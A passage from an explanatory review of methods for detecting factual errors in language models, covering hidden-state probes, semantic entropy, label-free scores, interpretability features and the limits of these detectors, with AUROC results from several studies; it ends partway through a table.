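The probe on the question's last token also did well, although the model had not yet written anything. It estimates how likely the model is to get the question wrong. If the model gives a right answer in one sample and a wrong one in another, the probe cannot tell which is right, because the question's hidden state is the same each time.

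A probe can also pool the hidden states of several tokens instead of using just one. Averaging them avoids having to locate the exact answer, but forty unremarkable tokens can dilute the signal from one doubtful date, just as they can in an average log-probability. Srey and colleagues found that averages and last-token states performed about equally well on short benchmark answers, which have fewer tokens to dilute the signal.

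The best layer usually lies between the middle of the network and its end. Hidden states near the output mostly serve to predict the next token, which may be a comma or a preposition. Mrykhin and Malykh compared layers in Qwen3 models and found that the best one for probing a finished answer was typically layer 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 57 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Because the best layer differed between models and also varied with the dataset, a developer has to repeat the search for each model. In Srey and colleagues' tests, giving the probe every layer at once did not always improve on a single layer, and it multiplies the number of weights to fit.

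A probe's performance depends as much on its training labels as on the hidden states. A probe trained on labels from a word-overlap grader learns to predict the grader's mistakes along with the model's. Srey and colleagues trained probes on the same Qwen3-8B answers using labels from two automatic text-comparison measures and a language-model judge. The judge's labels gave the highest AUROC throughout.

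### Predicting semantic entropy from one run

Grading answers requires reference answers, which most real questions lack. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training probes to predict semantic entropy, which can be computed from the model's own samples alone. For each training question, they stored the hidden state of one greedy answer and computed the discrete form of semantic entropy from ten more samples. After training, the probe needs only the hidden state of a single answer.

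They simplified the target to "high" or "low" entropy, choosing the cut-off that minimizes the total squared distance between each score and its group's average. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3. A cut between 0.3 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.31, while a cut between 1.6 and 1.9 gives 1.83, so the first is better. The probe outputs the probability that a question belongs to the high group.

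The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy in short answers from four models in the Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 families, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. Kossen and colleagues attributed some of the highest scores to the many yes-or-no questions in one of the four datasets. Such questions tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe could do well just by recognizing them.

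A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. Llama-2-7B answered TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

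On questions like those in the training data, the semantic entropy probes and the correctness probes were on average within about three AUROC points of each other at detecting errors, and neither was consistently ahead. Methods that sampled ten answers generally did better than both. The semantic entropy probes had a clearer advantage over the correctness probes on unfamiliar question sets. However, they share a weakness of semantic entropy itself. If a model repeats the same mistake in all ten samples, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to rate that answer as reliable.

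### Estimating the risk before the model answers

Kossen and colleagues found that their probes also worked from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, with slightly lower accuracy. A score available this early lets a system consult a source, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer without first generating a reply.

The difficulty is the label, since there is no answer yet to grade. Researchers have usually graded the greedy answer, but this can misrepresent the risk. Suppose a model gives the correct date with a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over many wrong dates. Its greedy answer is correct, so the label is "right", yet 70% of sampled answers would be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, replaced the single verdict with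 the share of wrong answers among N samples:

ŷ = (1/N) Σ Zⱼ,

where Zⱼ is 1 if the j-th sampled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. They call this a soft target and prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance. It is still rough. They used ten samples per question, and if the true error rate is 0.7, ten samples estimate it with a standard error of about 0.14. The probe's penalty becomes −ŷ log p − (1 − ŷ) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals ŷ.

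Their probe also learns which words of the question to read. It gives the hidden state hⱼ of each question token a weight

αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hₖ),

where q is a vector fitted in training and the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, and a logistic regression reads the weighted average. This is called attention pooling, and it allows the probe to rely mostly on a few informative tokens, perhaps an obscure name.

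They tested five models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of short factual questions (SQuAD and Natural Questions) and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Probe | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: plain average, greedy label | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Before the answer: attention pooling, greedy label | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
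| Before the answer: attention pooling, soft target | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| After the answer: attention pooling, soft target | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from attention pooling, with a smaller contribution from the soft target. The plain average was a weak baseline, though, because it used the last layer, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev's own comparison found that intermediate layers worked better. On HotpotQA, waiting until the model had answered made a large difference for this model, which is plausible if much of the uncertainty arises only as the model combines the facts. With Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, the early probe scored higher than the later one (0.82 versus 0.77), so differences of a few points between these probes are weak evidence that one is better.

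Asking the models to state their confidence before answering gave AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61. The attention probes did better than stated confidence for every model on SQuAD and Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA they did no better than the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.59.

### Reading more than one hidden state

A hidden state at one layer is a snapshot of a vector that changes from layer to layer. Each layer ℓ adds two contributions to it:

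xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ.

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from the other tokens in the text. The term m comes from a feed-forward network, which adds information stored in the model's parameters. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for which of the two dominates each update. How strongly the total update a + m points towards each token's hidden state gives one distribution over the tokens, and the attention scores give another. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It is small if the update followed the model's attention and large if the feed-forward network contributed more.

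Averaging over the tokens gives one score per layer, so a model with 36 layers has 36 scores. A small neural network uses these to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The method needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to the attention scores as well as the hidden states. On Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four datasets each, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. It beat every baseline, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and semantic entropy probes, in ten of the twelve cases. Its largest lead over Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was on SQuAD with Gemma-2 (0.81 against 0.72), but their classifier did better on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.82 against 0.77). The researchers emphasize that the network has fewer than 16,000 parameters, but a logistic regression on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 parameters.

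Mrykhin and Malykh kept the probe linear and changed the model's input. Among the vectors that represent the text, they inserted a few trainable vectors, called prompt embeddings, that don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts these embeddings together with the probe's weights so that the frozen model processes the text in a way that makes errors easier to detect. Five embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, plus the probe, have 24,577 trainable parameters in total.

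One study tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on trivia, school mathematics and medical examination questions. Prompt embeddings reliably improved on an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model size and question type. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The probes that used only the question also beat linear probes that used the finished answer in eight of the nine combinations.

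The gains require considerable computation in training. An ordinary probe can learn from stored hidden states, but every training step for a prompt embedding has to run through the language model. Mrykhin and Malykh needed about 85 minutes on one high-end GPU for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on the mathematics questions. Using the probe may also require an extra pass through the model. The inserted vectors change the hidden states and therefore what the model would write, so a system that keeps the original answer has to process it again with the vectors in place.

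A third source of information is the model's attention. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) describes an uncertainty head, a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models) attached to an already trained language model. It takes features derived from attention maps, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, and outputs a score for each factual claim. An automatic pipeline labelled the claims used for training. The head does not alter the model's text. Its developers report that it detects false claims better than earlier trained and untrained methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They released trained versions for Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, so users of those models can start without labelled data.

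Each of these methods outperformed the baselines its developers chose. To find out what produces such gains, Srey and colleagues tested 19 kinds of input under matched conditions on seven datasets. On data like the training data, linear probes on plain hidden states or attention features were hard to beat. Larger classifiers helped mainly when the input was weak. Adding token probabilities to hidden states reliably improved discrimination, which suggests that the two contain partly different information. The study did not include ICR scores or prompt embeddings, so it does not contradict the results reported for them, but it is a reason to ask how well the simple probes used as baselines for these methods had been set up.

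### Scores that need no labels

Hidden states can also yield an uncertainty estimate without any training. *INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures how far apart several sampled answers lie in the space of hidden states. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, gives the calculation in detail. It averages the hidden states within each sampled answer to get one vector per answer, computes the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors, and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry to keep the calculation stable. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's singular values, which describe how widely the vectors spread in different directions:

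s = (1/r) Σ log₁₀ σᵢ,

where r is the number of singular values. If there were only two, 1 and 0.01, the score would be −1. If the answers were more alike and both values were 0.01, it would be −2. A higher score therefore means greater disagreement. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore has to pay for several answers, but it does not need a second model to decide which of them mean the same thing.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents RAUQ, a method that combines token probabilities with signals from the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) whose behaviour is most closely related to errors. Each token's score also reflects confidence in the tokens before it. RAUQ needs neither labels nor repeated sampling. The developers tested it on nine models and 12 benchmarks covering questions, summaries and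 translations, and report that it outperformed 15 baselines and increased response time by less than 1%.

### Finding invented details in long answers

One score for a whole answer is of limited use if the answer is a page long and contains a single false date. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues therefore trained probes to score every token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). They focused on names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities, because each occupies a definite stretch of text. An interface could highlight a doubtful name as soon as it appears.

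Labelling was the expensive part. The researchers collected long answers to prompts that asked for many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two categories as invented. A human annotator who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with errors inserted into passages based on Wikipedia, the procedure found 729 of 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes may therefore learn to flag some true but obscure facts, which are harder to confirm on the web.

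The probe is again a logistic regression, reading a layer about 95% of the way through the network. Its training has to deal with the fact that often only part of a marked phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the final digits alone, and a probe trained to give every token a high score would learn to flag "born". Obeso and colleagues combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) · (penalty on each token) + ω · (penalty on the highest-scoring token of each entity).

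As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe at first learns from every token. Later, an invented entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token of a genuine entity must score low. An entity's final score is also its highest token score, so token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.9.

For long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding LoRA adapters, small trainable modules inside the language model, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, this version caught 72% of the invented ones.

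Unlike a linear probe, the adapters change what the model writes. The researchers limited these changes by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B kept its general abilities, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.89.

Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them remained about 0.10 AUROC behind on long text, regardless of the number of training examples. The focus on entities also leaves out many false statements. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is wrong (she was born in Warsaw), but both the person and the city exist. The labelling procedure sometimes marked the whole phrase, so the probes can catch some of these errors, though Obeso and colleagues did not design them to.

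### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, go back over it and continue for many more steps. The probability of the final answer is a poor guide to this process, as the earlier example of a 60–40 split between reasoning chains showed. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the hidden states at each intermediate answer whether that answer was correct. They report high accuracy and well-calibrated scores. They could also predict correctness to some extent from hidden states before the model had finished writing the intermediate answer.

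They then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning once an intermediate answer scored as reliable enough, which reduced the number of generated tokens by 24% without lowering performance. The same score could be used to alert a user when the model moves from an answer the probe rated highly to one it rated poorly, but the experiment did not test whether this would help users.

### Reading another model's text

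All the probes above need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they can't be used with most commercial chatbots. An alternative is to have an open model read the finished text and to probe that model's hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with their five models, probes on one model detected invented entities in another model's text with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than in its own text. Larger models were generally better detectors. Mrykhin and Malykh found the same on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-32B was usually the best at assessing answers from smaller models and from Gemma 3.

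Rathmayr and colleagues designed their Grounding Probes for systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. An observer model reads the passages, the question and the response in one pass, without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer and uses the result to estimate the probability that some part of the response lacks support in the passages.

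The researchers trained the probe on RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six models in which people had marked the unsupported parts. On 2,700 test responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 when the observer, the model that reads the responses, had 3 billion parameters to 0.894 when it had 14 billion. LettuceDetect, a classifier trained to mark unsupported passages, reached 0.864, and averaging its score with that of the larger observer's probe gave 0.924. Reading a response took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, depending on the observer. The researchers chose some settings on the test data, but they estimate that this raised the best AUROC by about 0.002. Running the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

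Unlike the other scores in this section, the observer probe's score measures whether a response is faithful to its passages. A faithful response can still be false if the passages are wrong. The observer also has no access to the writing model's probabilities or hidden states, so a sentence the model wrote with high confidence gets the same score as an identical sentence it wrote with low confidence. The score is therefore closer to an automated review than to a measure of the writing model's own uncertainty.

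Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "yes" as a score. For the 3-billion-parameter observer, this score had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.879 for the probe on the same model. The gap was at least 0.166 for all four observers. The researchers conclude that the hidden state contains information missing from the model's answer. They may be right, but part of the gap probably reflects training, because the probe learned what the annotators counted as unsupported from 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted model was given none.

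## What the hidden-state signal represents and which errors it misses

A probe with an AUROC of 0.88 detects something in the hidden state that correlates with errors, but we can't tell from the AUROC what it is. The strongest interpretation is that the hidden state reflects whether the answer is true. It might instead reflect how much the model learned about the subject, how hard the question is, or how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. Semantic entropy probes learn to predict this last kind of agreement, and they also detect errors.

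Which errors the signal misses depends on what it represents. A score based on familiarity can flag that a stated birthday for an obscure footballer may be wrong, but it will miss a popular myth about a famous one.

### Why prediction alone cannot decide

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people, 80 of them correctly, and 100 about obscure people, 30 of them correctly. A score that only separates famous people from obscure ones would reach an AUROC of 0.75. (Of the 9,900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 5,600 correctly and ties on 3,700, which count as half.) Despite this AUROC, the score would do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones within either group.

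Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for such shortcuts by comparing probes with classifiers that used only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the end of the models' training data. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. On the obscure facts alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Neither difference was distinguishable from noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. It also kept about 81% of its advantage over simple guessing when applied to a different question set without retraining.

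Kazei read the hidden state at the end of the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about probes that read the answer itself, which Orgad and colleagues found more accurate. The results do suggest that the same kind of probe can measure different things in different models. Even the Llama result could reflect familiarity with a name. A probe that detects familiarity could beat every text classifier, because the words of a question do not show how much the model learned about that name.

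### What an intervention adds

A pattern in the hidden state can predict errors without helping to cause them. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers change it and watch what happens. They take a direction d in the space of hidden states, add a multiple of it to the hidden state x,

x′ = x + αd,

and let the model continue from there. If the output changes, and random directions of the same size do not change it, the model's behaviour depends on d. The test has limits. It shows what the direction does to the output, which may be less than its label implies, and a large α can push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

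Researchers also need a way to find candidate directions. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ.

Here b is a fixed offset and aⱼ is the activation of the j-th direction. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the number of active directions, so only a few of the aⱼ are above zero for any token. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

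### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

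For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group, across all four types of entity. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

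The researchers then tested interventions on the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity. Editing the model's weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly. For example, the unaltered model refused a question about Wilson Brown's date of birth, but it answered August 1, 1994 when the "known" feature was strengthened. The reverse intervention made the model refuse a question about where LeBron James was born.

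Part of the effect comes from changes in attention. In later layers, certain attention heads collect facts from the tokens of a name and move them to the position where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, while strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more to it.

This is good evidence that the model uses something like recognition. But the interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Discarding the middle cases also made the two groups easier to separate. The signal was weaker on the harder task of detecting whether the model knows a particular fact about a name, rather than whether it recognizes the name. Among questions the chat model answered, the best single feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of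 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature was active on passages about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

### A default refusal and how it misfires

Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability research site. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and contribute to an output token. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess about an unfamiliar name. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him.

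In the chat, the graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that promote the apology. The chat format activates them whatever the question, so the model refuses by default. It answers a question about Michael Jordan because features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. The name Batkin activates no such features, so the model refuses.

To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

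The mechanism may also explain some invented answers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. On this account, the error occurred because the name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact. A familiarity score would therefore make such answers look more reliable than they are.

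The evidence comes from a handful of prompts and doesn't show how often such misfires occur. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that succeeded were much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Factors other than familiarity also influence it. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that playing the role of a child strengthened the model's "I don't know" response to a question it could normally answer, and that a feature related to a problem's difficulty affected the same pathway.

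### Tests on newer models

Kazei's 2026 experiments confirm that a single direction in the hidden state can trigger refusals. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state in this direction could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third of these replies were real refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced the same proportion of real refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left originally correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, while the knowledge behind the reply lies elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their near-100% rate may include some replies that opened with a refusal and then gave an answer.

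Qwen3-1.7B also refused a narrower set of questions than the default-refusal account predicts. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It never refused a question about an obscure older fact, although it got two-thirds of those wrong. The search for a feature specific to invented answers also found none in this model. Kazei interprets inventing an answer as the ordinary answering process with a fact missing.

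In Gemma 3, a newer model family than the one Ferrando and colleagues studied, features that predicted errors were only weakly linked to causing them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They found many features that predicted wrong answers, screened out those that depended heavily on the prompt's format, the order or lettering of the options, or the topic, and altered the rest one at a time. Altering these features in the question or the options shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer more than altering random features did. But few wrong answers became right, and the same change could help under one prompt and hurt under another.

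This result casts some doubt on claims that individual features represent particular kinds of error. *HalluSAE* (2026), for example, links some features to wrong numbers and others to swapped names. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted its method to Gemma 3, 95.5% of the features it selected failed their screening. However, the screening rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth on at least one of four measures, so about 59% of all features would fail by chance if the measures were unrelated. The multiple-choice format also differs from free text, where swapped names and wrong numbers normally occur.

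### Errors made with high certainty

A model can give a wrong answer with little uncertainty even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then asked the questions again after an irrelevant introduction. One version described a child who wanted help with a school project. The other, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a test.

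The researchers measured the certainty of the resulting wrong answers by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Post-training made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more. Certainty on wrong answers was at least as high for Gemma 2 27B as for the 9-billion-parameter version.

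These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Llama-3.1-8B made a high-probability error after at least one of the two introductions, 27% had such an error after both, compared with an overlap of under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

Simhi and colleagues picked introductions that provoked errors and left out every question the model could not reliably answer, so the 10% to 40% range is not a rate for everyday use. Their results show that low uncertainty does not guarantee a right answer, even when the model has the necessary knowledge. The model answers these questions correctly without the introduction, so users could expose many such errors by asking again in plain words.

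### Errors the model repeats

Asking the model again doesn't help detect an error if it gives the same wrong answer each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used, so more errors count as self-consistent.

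Among nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples when answering trivia and school-science questions. But they made about the same number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. If the trend continues in today's much larger models, estimates based on disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking proportion of their errors.

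Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to see which methods still worked. They compared right answers with self-consistent errors and, separately, with errors that varied. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
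| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because they are defined as errors on which the samples agree. It can even do worse than chance (0.5), since correct answers sometimes vary between samples and so look less certain than these errors. The probes were less accurate on self-consistent errors than on others but still well above chance, so the hidden state must contain something besides the expected agreement among answers. That could still be familiarity or difficulty, if self-consistent errors are more common on certain subjects.

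Adding the second model improved every result on self-consistent errors. Models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But the gain probably comes from the second model's knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own hidden states.

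### Why a learned falsehood can look like knowledge

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable, without labeling any sentence as true or false. If many pages repeat a misconception, the model learns it the same way it learns a fact. When a question touches on the misconception, the model can retrieve it as readily as a correct answer, with high token probabilities and answers that agree across repeated samples.

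A model can learn associations that lead it to a false answer, even if that falsehood never appeared in its training data. For example, a model that has often seen Marie Curie's name alongside Paris, where she worked, might give Paris as her birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes such "associated" errors from "unassociated" ones, in which the answer has little connection to what the model learned about the subject. It concludes that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Detectors worked best on unassociated errors and had trouble with associated ones, which arise from the same recall process as correct answers. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, where users may be less inclined to check.

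*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls an error a "delusion" when the model's degree of belief in it is unusually high, and reports that delusions persist even when the model is given evidence against them. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause them, but they tested neither explanation.

### Can a model's own signals separate truth from error?

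In May 2026 Yona and colleagues conjectured that models may fundamentally lack the information to separate all truths from errors. They were considering factual questions with clear answers, especially about rare subjects, when the model has no search tool. If they are right, no threshold could remove every error without also withholding some right answers. They argue that models have become more accurate on such questions mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognizing which facts they lack.

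Researchers who doubt that hidden states can reveal every error cite the usual AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85, the poor performance of many probes on unfamiliar data, and the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to admit deliberate safety violations did not learn to admit factual errors. One explanation is that a model cannot report an error if its internal state is the same as it would be for a right answer. These researchers also cite mathematical proofs that some errors are unavoidable. The best known shows that a calibrated model must sometimes invent facts of the kind that cannot be inferred from other facts, but this proof applies to what a model generates and does not limit what a detector could find afterwards.

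The strongest counter-evidence comes from probes that detect errors that are not apparent in the text. On trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues' probe on the exact answer clearly outperformed scores based on the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues' probes detected many self-consistent errors that sampling could not. Hidden states therefore often contain more information about errors than the answers do. Some of the figures behind the 0.70 to 0.85 range, such as those for semantic entropy, underestimate how much information hidden states contain.

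This evidence is consistent with the conjecture, which is only that the separation cannot be perfect. Orgad and colleagues' highest scores came from mathematics and pronoun questions, which are outside its scope. Tan and colleagues' probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors when the training questions came from a different set. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that better probes might narrow the gap, but they doubt that a model has one representation of truth that covers every rare fact. The conjecture is hard to refute as stated, since a probe may fail only because it is poorly designed or trained. A probe that scored close to 1.0 on self-consistent errors about unfamiliar subjects would be strong evidence against it, but none of the probes in these studies comes near that.

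The case for the conjecture also depends on the type of error. When a model can answer the plain question correctly, as in Simhi and colleagues' experiment, it already contains the information needed to expose the error. When it never learned the fact, weak recognition of the subject can at least indicate that the answer may be wrong. When it has thoroughly learned a falsehood, there may be no internal sign of the error, and exposing it requires an outside source or a second model that did not learn the same falsehood.

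## How many errors a detector catches, and at what cost

Tan and colleagues compared probes with other signals one at a time, but a developer who already records token probabilities and samples several answers needs to know how many more errors a probe would catch. The developer also needs to know how many right answers the system would withhold and how many of its warnings would be false, which a gain in AUROC does not show.

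### What a probe adds to other signals

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline from everything they could use without hidden states. Separate classifiers used which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, the question, and a group of generation signals, including token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another classifier combined their scores. The researchers then added a probe's score and measured how much AUROC rose on the same test questions.

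Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. A response counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | Probe alone | Baseline and probe | Gain |
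|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Used alone, the probes did best on the open-ended task, but they also added the least to token probabilities there. This is partly because the two signals overlap. A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe that reads those states may detect the same uncertainty that the probabilities already show. Suppose each method catches 70 of 100 errors. The probe would catch about 21 of the 30 errors that token probabilities miss if the two signals were unrelated, but none of them if both methods caught the same 70.

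The open-ended baseline also left little room for improvement. Qwen's baseline AUROC was 0.989, so it could rise by at most 0.011. The probes closed about 14% of the remaining distance to 1.0 on the open-ended task and 16% to 17% on multiple choice, so the two results are closer than they look from the gains of 0.004 and 0.039. Changing how the probe represented Qwen's catalogue numbers raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the baseline reached only 0.004.

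The open-ended baseline was so strong partly because the same catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the catalogue numbers in the response reached 0.983. Li and colleagues could not estimate performance on numbers absent from the training data, though in practice a program could look the number up. The multiple-choice result is therefore the better guide to what hidden states add.

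A weak baseline can make the same probe look much more valuable. Without the generation signals, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.82 to 0.57 and the probe's gain grew to 0.26, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

A probe can still be useful when the gain is small. The probe needed only one response to each question, while the baseline needed several sampled responses. On its own, the probe also did slightly better than the baseline on multiple-choice questions. This evidence comes from two small models in one field, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

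### Using a probe on new kinds of questions

Users ask questions that differ from a probe's training data. Srey and colleagues measured how this difference affects error detection by training probes on one dataset and testing them on others. The seven datasets used short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The table shows AUROC for probes tested on their training dataset, on another dataset with the same question format, and on one with a different format.

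| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
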